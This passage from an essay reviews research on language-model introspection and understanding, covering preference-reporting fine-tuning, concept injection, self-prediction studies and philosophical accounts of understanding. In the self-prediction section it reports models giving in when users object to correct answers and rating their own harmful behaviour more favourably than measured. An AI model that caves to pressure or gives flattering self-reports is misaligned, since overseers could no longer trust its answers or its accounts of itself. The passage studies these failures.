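The training also improved the models' descriptions of choices they made as characters who hadn't appeared in the fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because nobody had randomised these preferences. A model that uses common sense to choose Valjean's cereal can also use common sense to describe the choice. The training may also have mainly taught the models how to use the scale.

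Using random weights doesn't show what caused the reports. Plunkett and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may have instilled the weights and, as a side effect, a separate disposition to report them correctly. Similarly, parents might make a boy punctual by telling him how punctual he is. He would also learn to describe himself as punctual, and he might go on doing so even if he later started being late.

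It is also unclear whose preferences the models report. A model might learn from the examples that Macbeth dislikes large condos, much as it could from a novel, and use this to choose for him and to answer questions about him. It could do so without knowing anything about itself.

### When choices and reports share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models so they could examine the models' internals. They saved copies of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, as it learned the characters' preferences. An early copy already chose well, and the weights it used in its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones. But the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those it used. In a later copy, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The training consisted only of choices,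 so the accurate reports emerged without practice at reporting.

Children in Karmiloff-Smith's studies also became skilled at tasks before they could describe how they did them. She thought they first had to represent the skill in a new form. Atkinson and colleagues suggest more simply that the model could already put information into words if the information was available early enough, but that its preferences at first came too late. When they removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later copy held its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first copy did. Their explanation is closer to Abrahamsen's account, in which a child connects an existing skill to concepts she already has.

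A test of the idea used a smaller model with 40 layers, which normally learned to choose but not to report. When only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained, its reports became much more accurate.

The researchers also looked for a common cause of the models' choices and reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. Then they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same parts matter equally for both tasks, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

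This is the kind of evidence Davies wanted for tacit knowledge, a component that helps cause several different answers. It also makes the models less like the man who only repeats what his parents told him. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't tell from them whether a particular model's reports have the right cause. As Atkinson and colleagues point out, an accurate model with a low score might be describing itself through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

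Even a shared cause may be very simple. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to take risky gambles, and it described itself as a risk-taker. They got the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. An unrelated pattern did the same for a model that wrote insecure code. Perhaps the first pattern just makes the idea of risk more prominent, so that the model picks the gamble and also answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Its answer would be true and have the right cause, but the model need not represent the fact that *it* takes risks. This explanation is harder to extend to Macbeth, because a report about him must give a suitable number for each of five attributes.

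### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about tendencies they already had. Their twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each of the larger ones both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used nine behavioural evaluations. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate varies from one school subject to another, so a model that knew itself should be able to predict where it gives in most. The researchers correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones and averaged the results over models and evaluations:

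| Who predicts, and about whom | Given only a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.10 | +0.35 |

When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. They did better when they saw the exact questions, but this may not show self-knowledge, because anyone who reads a hard question can see that many models might waver on it. The researchers therefore asked the same models to make the predictions about capable AI agents in general. If the models had been relying on self-knowledge, these predictions should have been worse, but they were about as good as before.

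Each model was asked only about itself, yet the average of the other models' answers matched a model's behaviour better than its own answer did. Averaging favours the group because individual errors partly cancel out. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar tested each model's answers separately against its own behaviour and that of the other models. The correlation was +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the others', so the answers were hardly more accurate about the model that gave them.

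Giving models a record of their own past behaviour raised the correlation to +0.19, but another model that read the same record reached +0.28. The useful information was in the record and available to any reader.

If all models behaved alike, general knowledge about AI would also be accurate self-knowledge, and these controls would prove little. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. The share was about 4 per cent in a test of ability, where models tend to find the same subjects hard, but about 97 per cent in tests of whether models follow a policy while carrying out tasks. In the two policy evaluations, models predicted better about themselves than about AI agents in general (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02). But the other models' answers did about as well or better, at +0.24 and +0.21. The models saw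 only the beginning of each task, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast.

Models' estimates did clearly change when they were asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower. In the test of ability, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher, so the difference looks like a bias in their own favor rather than a habit of giving low numbers.

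Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, but a flattering answer like this doesn't prove ignorance. A person who knows that he gives in under pressure may still deny it. When models chose which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, their answers had a correlation of +0.22 with their actual behaviour, compared with +0.04 for direct questions. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from misreporting. But the models' answers fitted other models almost as well as themselves, which would be surprising if they were hiding detailed self-knowledge.

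### Weights and rates

The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of self-knowledge. Macbeth's weight for ceiling height affects each choice between condos, so the model needs to represent something like it every time it chooses. But how often a model gives in to users is a fact about many conversations and can't be determined from a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar offer roughly this explanation. Similarly, Anna can say at once that she prefers tea to coffee but would have to guess how often she interrupts people.

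The models may also need a lot of narrow training before they can report a pattern. Several smaller models in Atkinson and colleagues' experiments learned the preferences well but never reported them accurately, and some of their reports tended toward the opposite of what they had learned. Tendencies that a model picks up in ordinary training may never become easy to report.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the particular kind of prediction they had practised, but they also began to behave differently, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

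*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In support of such access, it cites an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But as Plunkett and colleagues note, a model could do this by working out its answer and extracting the detail it needs, without knowing why it would give that answer.

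Researchers could test the explanation from weights and rates by fine-tuning a model to give in to objections at randomly chosen rates, such as 70 per cent for history and 20 per cent for chemistry, without ever stating the figures. If the model could then report them, the fact that a rate belongs to no single answer would not explain why models predict their own rates so badly.

### Planted concepts

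Researchers can study the causes of a report more directly by changing a model's internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern of numbers that roughly corresponds to the word's meaning, in this case bread. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

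Lindsey asked models whether they detected an injected thought, rather than what they were thinking about, because a model could answer the second question without having registered anything about itself. If a planted pattern makes the word "love" more likely, the model may write "I am thinking about love". To report an injected thought before mentioning the word, a model seems to need some internal sign that the thought is there. Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. In one of the odder failures, after Lindsey planted "ocean", the reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

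Three other studies found similar abilities in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large models with 821 concepts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, planted a concept in an earlier part of the conversation and stopped planting it before asking about it, so the model had to detect a trace of its past activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared models at different stages of training.

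| Study | Model | Noticed a planted concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% (and named it) | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0 in 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 0.3%; 39.9% after reading about introspection | 0.2%; 0.8% |
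| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3, 27 billion, before chat training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3, after chat training | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | the same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

A model's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Before chat training, Gemma reported detecting a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one was present. In another family of models, the ability to tell these two cases apart first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

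A model that answers "no" may still contain signs of detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the answer forming at each layer and found that "yes" approached 100 per cent near layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply before the output. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse also made it detect far more. Shanks and St. John warned psychologists that an insensitive question can miss what people know, and this evidently applies to models too.

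The models often can't identify the concept they have detected. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3 named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time, and that about three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that models detect something unusual and then make up its content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model did better when it could choose from nine concepts. It almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Correct answers are hard to interpret, though, because planting a concept may make the model more likely to output that concept's name even if it hasn't recognised anything.

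Planted patterns also make models agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, Qwen3 reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it had an injected thought itself, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. But at many other layers, it answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had an injected thought.

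Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the models were specifically detecting changes to their internal activity. On some trials, the researchers left that activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may notice only that something is odd, without knowing whether the cause is in their internal activity or in the prompt.

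Singh and colleagues also doubt that detection requires a model to represent its own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passed a certain level. The message would be true and have the right cause, but the program would not be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a planted disturbance can be very easy to locate. They disturbed the model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. A probe, a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activity, was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Even when the model was untrained and its weights were random, a probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. So the disturbance leaves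 a trace that spreads through the network without any training, and the model only has to learn to read it.

These experiments show that a model's internal states can sometimes cause it to report them accurately, but not that it can notice its own habits. When a model puts size adjectives before colour adjectives, nothing unusual happens inside it, so an ability to detect disturbances wouldn't help it notice this habit.

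### How Claude described its addition

Anthropic's case of 36 + 59 involves ordinary processing, with nothing planted. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model ran two calculations in parallel, a rough estimate of the sum and an exact last digit, which together determine the answer. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95. But the model described the school method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

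The description is partly right, since both methods get the last digit from 6 and 9. But the model found the tens by estimating rather than by carrying, as the school method does. Any pupil could have given the same description without knowing anything about Claude, so general knowledge is enough to explain it. Researchers could test what causes the description by interfering with the estimate and asking again. If the model got the sum wrong but still described carrying the one, its description would not depend on how it had calculated.

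Claude had to describe the steps of a calculation, whereas the models that chose for Macbeth only had to report what mattered to them and how much. People also find steps harder to describe. A buyer may know that she chose a condo for its light but have no idea how her brain weighed the light against the price.

Claude may have some access to the traces of its calculation, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could detect a concept from earlier in the conversation. Training might therefore improve descriptions of such calculations, as it did for the random weights. But researchers would need correct descriptions to train on, and nobody has them for most of what models do.

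### Using grammar and analysing it

Researchers can compare a model's statements about grammar with its own preferences, which they can read from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. But probability doesn't measure grammar alone. The ungrammatical "I loves you" may be more probable than the grammatical "Zebras embroider tents" because people more often want to say the first thing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on both its message and its grammar. If two sentences have nearly the same message, the difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. On average, the models in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than their ungrammatical counterparts.

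Song and colleagues found that a model's preferences between sentences, measured by the probabilities it assigns them, agree only weakly with its direct answers about grammar. Those answers match the preferences of a very similar model about as well. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights chose the grammatical sentence more accurately by probability, but larger ones did so more accurately when asked. A large model's answers must therefore draw on something besides its own preferences, perhaps information about grammar in its training text.

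The researchers then asked which of two words better continues a text. A model might find it easier to report its own preferences here, because language models first learn by predicting words in text. The texts included grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, where the answers and the probabilities couldn't agree just because both were correct. Again, the researchers found no advantage for a model's answers about itself.

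Analysing a sentence takes more than judging whether it is grammatical. If a model draws a tree diagram of "small red box" in which "red box" forms a unit, and explains that size adjectives come before colour adjectives, that is some evidence that it knows a theory of English. But a linguist who studies Indonesian without speaking it can do the same for Indonesian, even though she doesn't use the grammar she describes. Similarly, a model's diagram could be right about English even if the model processed "small red" as the unit. To find out which unit it uses, researchers would have to examine its internal activity.

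The random-weight method could also be adapted to grammar. Researchers could invent an adjective order that no known language uses, fine-tune a model on phrases that follow it, and ask the model to state the order. The model couldn't have learned the answer from a grammar book. If it answered correctly, researchers could change the part of the network that produces the order and see whether the stated rule changed too.

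## Understanding why a pattern holds

If that experiment works and a model correctly states the adjective order researchers invented for it, the model would be aware of the rule behind its phrases. But it couldn't explain why that order is right, because the researchers chose it arbitrarily. Most patterns do have an explanation, but a person can know a pattern, and know that she follows it, without knowing what explains it. Philosophers usually study the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why by looking at single events, where the difference is easier to see.

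### The child and the faulty wiring

Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, holds that someone can know the cause of an event and still not understand why it happened. Suppose a house burns down and a child asks her mother why. Her mother, who has spoken to the fire service, correctly tells her that the cause was faulty wiring. The child has good reason to trust her mother, so she now knows why the house burned down, but she has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

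An electrician knows that a current heats whatever it passes through:

heat in watts = (current in amps)² × (resistance in ohms)

A sound joint between two wires might have a resistance of 0.01 ohms, so a current of 10 amps produces only 1 watt of heat. If the joint works loose and its resistance rises to 1 ohm, the same current produces 100 watts in a very small space, which can set fire to the wood around it. Knowing this, the electrician can work out things that the child can't work out from what her mother told her: there would have been no fire with the power off, 5 amps would have produced only a quarter of the heat, and a loose socket next door is dangerous.

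Pritchard concludes that understanding is a kind of cognitive achievement. The child owes her answer almost entirely to her mother, whereas someone who understands has to work out for herself how the facts fit together. Lawler replies in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements* that this account is too demanding for simple cases. Someone who sees an elbow hit a cup understands at once why the coffee spilled, though understanding this is hardly an achievement.

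Most philosophers say that understanding requires "grasping" something, but they disagree about what grasping is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* surveys attempts to explain it in terms of explanation, abilities, knowledge of causes, and the use of mental representations.

### Knowledge of causes

On the traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, understanding why something happened is knowing its cause. Paulina Sliwa, who argues that understanding is nothing more than knowledge, can say that the child understands why the house burned down, but not very well. The electrician understands it better because she knows more about how the wiring caused the fire.

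This is a reasonable reply, but the mother could also tell her daughter that loose joints have high resistance and that resistance produces heat. The child might believe both sentences and understand no more than before. Sliwa can answer that someone who doesn't know what resistance is can't know facts about it. But then she has to say what the child needs beyond believing true sentences from a reliable source, and her critics will say that this is understanding.

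Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, offers a way to keep the traditional view by holding that people grasp the causal relationship itself, not a proposition about it. This fits the child, who accepts that the wiring caused the fire but doesn't see how the fire depended on it. It is less helpful with an example that Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, takes from earlier work, in which a scientist has identified oxygen as the decisive factor in a reaction but doesn't understand why the reaction depends on it. She may know exactly what would happen with more oxygen or none, and so grasp the dependence without having an explanation for it.

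Pritchard also thinks people can understand why something happened without knowing why. Suppose the mother got her answer from a real firefighter outside the house. Everyone else in the street was dressed as a firefighter for a costume party and would have made something up, and she could easily have asked one of them. Pritchard says this kind of luck, which Silva also discusses, prevents her from knowing why the house burned down but not from understanding why. Many people would say she does know, so the case is no stronger than Silva's own examples. Grimm had already argued, in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. He added that people can't always tell whether they understand something.

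If Sliwa is right, understanding why a fire started doesn't require awareness of a general principle. A child only has to be aware that the wiring caused this particular fire.

### Explanations and abilities

Michael Strevens holds that understanding why something happened means grasping a correct explanation of it. Wei quotes his slogan, "No understanding without explanation". If the explanation includes a general principle, as the electrician's does, the person must grasp that principle too, so this account requires more theoretical awareness than Sliwa's.

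The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people can understand without having an explanation. Planets sometimes seem to reverse direction in the night sky, and Lipton recalled first understanding why when he saw a moving model in a planetarium. A visitor might see from such a model that the Earth overtakes the other planet, but be unable to put this into words. Strevens could reply that she has grasped an explanation as a picture. That seems right, but it makes it harder to say what grasping an explanation involves, since the child can state her explanation and the visitor can't.

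Alison Hills answers by listing what people who understand can do. Someone who understands why a thing is so can, at least to some extent:

1. follow another person's explanation of it,
2. explain it in her own words,
3. infer the effect from the cause, and identify the cause when she is given the effect,
4. do the same in similar cases she hasn't met before.

The child can do almost none of this. She can repeat her mother's words, but she can't say whether a loose socket is dangerous. The scientist with the oxygen can do more, and would probably fail only when asked to explain the dependence or predict a different kind of reaction. Hills's account also fits Galen's objection to the Empiricists, who had no systematic way to treat unfamiliar cases.

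The second ability requires some awareness of the reason, because a person can't explain in her own words what she isn't aware of. But she doesn't have to be able to state a law. Many people can explain that a bad connection gets hot, and can spot other bad connections, without knowing the formula.

The most difficult case for Hills is a system that has all the abilities for the wrong reason. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. If the table covered every question anyone would ever ask about electrical fires, the machine would seem to explain them and to reason about new ones, but would only be retrieving entries. Hills can reply that a finite table leaves out infinitely many possible cases, so the machine doesn't have the fourth ability in general, but people can't handle infinitely many cases either.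 The better reply is that the answers have to come from some connection between the cases. That makes understanding depend on what happens inside a system as well as on what it can do.

### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that a person understands something to the extent that she has an accurate and compact internal representation of it from which she can generate useful information. The electrician, for example, stores one formula and uses it to work out the facts about each joint and current, instead of storing every fact separately. Block's machine has all the facts but no compact representation of them, so by this standard it understands very little.

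A person or a machine can use a compact representation without being aware of it. Wilkenfeld's account is therefore the easiest for a trained system to satisfy, and it separates understanding from theoretical awareness most clearly.

Wilkenfeld's account may be too easy to satisfy. Two hundred adjectives form 19,900 pairs, but a student who learns the textbook list and knows which of its eight categories each adjective belongs to can order almost any pair from just 200 labels. Nothing in the list explains why size comes before colour. Wilkenfeld can say that the student understands adjective order to some degree, and that anyone who can derive the order from subjectivity understands it better because she needs even less information. That is a plausible account of understanding a *subject*, but a less plausible account of understanding *why*, because a compact description of a pattern may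 leave out the reason for it.

### Degrees of understanding

Wei formalizes the idea that people can understand things more or less well. In the logic of awareness, Lena's information was the set of possible worlds she couldn't rule out. Earlier logicians had used the same idea to define knowing why. An agent knows why φ if she knows φ and has a single explanation of φ that works in all the worlds she can't rule out. Wei grades each explanation with a whole number from 0 up, and an agent understands why φ at level *n* only if she has an explanation graded *n* or higher.

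| Level | What it represents | The house fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal understanding, the same as knowing why | "The wiring was faulty." |
| 2 | Everyday understanding | Being able to explain also why faulty wiring starts fires |
| Some higher level | A scientist's understanding | Deriving the heat from the physics of metals |
| ω | Ideal understanding, which requires every finite level | Nobody reaches it |

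Level 2 draws on Wei's earlier proposal that ordinary understanding requires two explanations, one of the event and another of why the first explains it. The child has only the first. Sliwa and Pritchard could agree that she is at level 1 but not level 2, and their disagreement would then be partly about which level should be called "understanding".

The logic also has rules for combining explanations. Suppose an investigator knows that either lightning or a power line started a forest fire, and could explain the fire in either case. She can combine the two explanations into "one or the other", which works in every world she considers possible but doesn't specify the cause. Wei therefore requires the combined explanation to have a lower grade than either original. Two explanations of grade 1 combine into one of grade 0, which supports no understanding. But two of grade 2 may combine into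 one of grade 1, and the investigator would then count as knowing why the forest burned. That seems too generous, since she doesn't know which one caused the fire.

This language can also express that one agent understands why φ better than another does. If the number of levels is fixed, such comparisons add nothing new, because statements about the levels each agent reaches can replace them, but this doesn't work with infinitely many levels. The logic doesn't determine which explanations deserve a high grade, so it can't by itself be used to measure how well a particular person or program understands anything.

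### Concepts, facts and principles in a network

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and look for each in the internal workings of trained networks.

In the lowest tier, *conceptual understanding*, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared when the model processed a picture of the bridge or text in several languages that named or merely described it. The pattern was strongest for this bridge and weaker for similar ones. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.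 The pattern therefore influences what the model writes.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, and sometimes keeps track of facts as they change. The best example is a small network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which a single move can turn over many of the opponent's discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Researchers trained the network only on such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board. They also removed every game with a particular opening from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The network learned to make legal moves, even in games with that opening.

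Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from the network's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. Simple probes failed when researchers looked for black and white discs, but succeeded when Neel Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead. When researchers changed a disc in this internal record, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Near the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less on the record. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts are good enough when few empty squares remain.

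The highest tier is *principled understanding*, in which a model has a compact procedure that connects many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that adds on a circle. They say its procedure functionally satisfies the main philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding, because it provides a network of explanatory connections (Strevens), compresses many cases into one method (Wilkenfeld), and gives correct answers to new sums (Hills).

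The network meets Wilkenfeld's standard for understanding, because it replaced a table of memorised sums with a few circles and uses them to generate answers it never saw. But it has only part of one ability on Hills's list, because it can get new sums right but can't follow or give an explanation. It is also doubtful that the network meets Strevens's standard. We can use its procedure to explain its answers, but nothing in the network represents that procedure as the reason for an answer. A pocket calculator also contains a compact procedure for addition, and few people would say that it understands why 2 and 2 make 4.

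Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its procedure from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's. That difference matters more for how we explain the two devices than for what they understand now, since a hand-designed copy of the network would work exactly the same way.

They also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle for a new kind of problem. They wrote that language models usually struggle with fluid understanding, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. This is out of date, because later models have improved greatly on these puzzles, including a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. Current models can therefore find and apply many unfamiliar rules. We can't tell from the scores whether they use one compact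 procedure or many narrow ones.

### Good mechanisms among crude ones

This matters because a large model may contain both. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix of mechanisms" that run at the same time and often don't coordinate. For example, Claude 3.5 used at least two routes to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" made all sports more likely, including football, while the name made basketball more likely. Othello-GPT likewise has narrow rules alongside its record of the board. Some of these rules favour certain squares just because the game is nearly over.

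Crude mechanisms can also override a good one. In experiments on logical arguments, researchers found a part of a model that correctly processed an argument's form, whatever its subject. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits, because other parts responded to how believable the statements were and outweighed the part that handled logic.

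Finding a mechanism of the right kind doesn't show that a model understands, because the mechanism may not determine the model's answers. Good answers don't show it either, because a large enough collection of shortcuts can produce them. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't trust a model's understanding in the way we trust a person's, even when some of that understanding is real.

People have the same weakness with arguments, which psychologists call belief bias and have found in many experiments. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but think that people can notice and override them, and that they look for a few principles to cover many cases. This is a fair description of scientists at work, but probably a less accurate one of most people most of the time. A model that writes out its reasoning may also be able to check the form of an argument before it answers,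 so the comparison could change as models improve.

Researchers can already partly separate the two kinds of mechanism. They measured how much a model's average error would grow if they slightly changed different parts of its weights. The average grows more when the changed part is one the model uses for many inputs than when it is one used for only a few. When the researchers removed the parts used for only a few inputs, the model became much worse at reciting text and recalling facts, but could still reason logically almost as well as before.

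### Defining a concept and using it

Unlike the network that adds on a circle, a language model can at least attempt everything on Hills's list. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, fake settlements that were supposedly just façades.

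Mancoridis and colleagues began by asking why exams work for people. A person could misunderstand the haiku, a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, in countless ways. In practice, people make only a few common mistakes, such as thinking the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and each mistake leads to predictable errors. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule them all out. They call the smallest set of questions that does this a keystone. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it might answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept.

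"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as its initial test of understanding. Seven models each had to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time.

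The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows how often the models got these tasks wrong when they had defined the concept correctly. The rows for the three subjects are simple averages over the seven models.

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
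| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall, as reported | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent wrong answers in the classification task. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for this task so that guessing would score 1, so the paper reports 0.55 instead of 28 per cent. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, objects that this inflates the numbers, but it also halves the other two columns, which the paper hadn't doubled. Two of the models failed all nine tasks that asked them to generate an example from game theory, so their rate of 1.00 means 100 per cent.

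In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Like Ryle's chess player, it could state the rule but not follow it, although when the researchers asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

### What the failures measure

Some of the tasks required much more than the concept. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player chooses at random between actions, with probabilities that leave neither player anything to gain by changing. A model might have had to invent a game in which Player 1 takes the first of two actions with a probability of 0.3. To do this, it must choose *Player 2's* payoffs so that both of Player 2's options are equally good. For example, one option could pay Player 2 either 8 or 2, depending on what Player 1 does, and the other either 1 or 5:

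0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8
0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8

A student who had learned the definition might well adjust Player 1's payoffs instead and get it wrong. Another constraint, which a prompt could impose on symmetric games, seems impossible to meet because it requires every number in the two players' combined payoffs to be different. In a symmetric game, each player's payoffs are the other's with the roles swapped, so every number has to appear at least twice.

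The psychological examples have a different problem, which is that the correct answers are partly a matter of opinion. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as correct. People can reasonably disagree about whether someone who worries about a secretive girlfriend is "catastrophizing", so some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be reasonable too.

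One might also object that a definition alone is a poor keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tried also requiring some correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten further questions right. The stricter requirement helped only a little. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. If the questions are independent, a model that is right 72 per cent of the time will get all ten right in only about 4 per cent of attempts, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time will do so in about 35 per cent.

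These objections weaken the numbers, especially for game theory, but they don't account for all the errors. Classifying a poem as a haiku requires little beyond the concept and the ability to count syllables, and the models still got more than a quarter of the literary examples wrong. The results count against the idea that a model that can explain a concept can also apply it. They are only indirect evidence about understanding *why*, because nobody asked the models to explain why anything happened. The results fit easily with Hills's account, which treats explaining and applying as separate abilities, so a model may have one without the other.

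### Contradictions and newer models

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had consistent but mistaken concepts or no stable concepts. They asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, and later to classify them. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. Neither model can have been applying one mistaken definition throughout, because its answers would then have been consistent.

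Models trained to reason step by step did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each contradicted themselves in about 2 per cent of cases. In another test, models wrote their own questions on a topic, answered them and then graded the answers. About 33 per cent of o3-mini's grades were wrong by the test's standard. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected the answer. So a model can understand a subject well enough to answer a question but not well enough to recognise that its answer is right.

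Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the far more capable models of 2026. The closest work is *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), a small experiment with a different task, in which two models competed in a simulated market where sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in about 27 per cent of cases but carried it out in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini described it about as often and carried it out about 15 per cent of the time.

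In its best condition, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy and carried it out equally often, in 25.9 per cent of cases, and the paper concludes that the gap between the two had closed. But its table also lists a gap of 14.8 per cent for this condition, which probably means that the model described the strategy correctly but failed to carry it out in that share of cases. If so, it must also have carried out the right strategy without describing it correctly in another 14.8 per cent. The equal rates alone don't show that the model acts on what it can explain.

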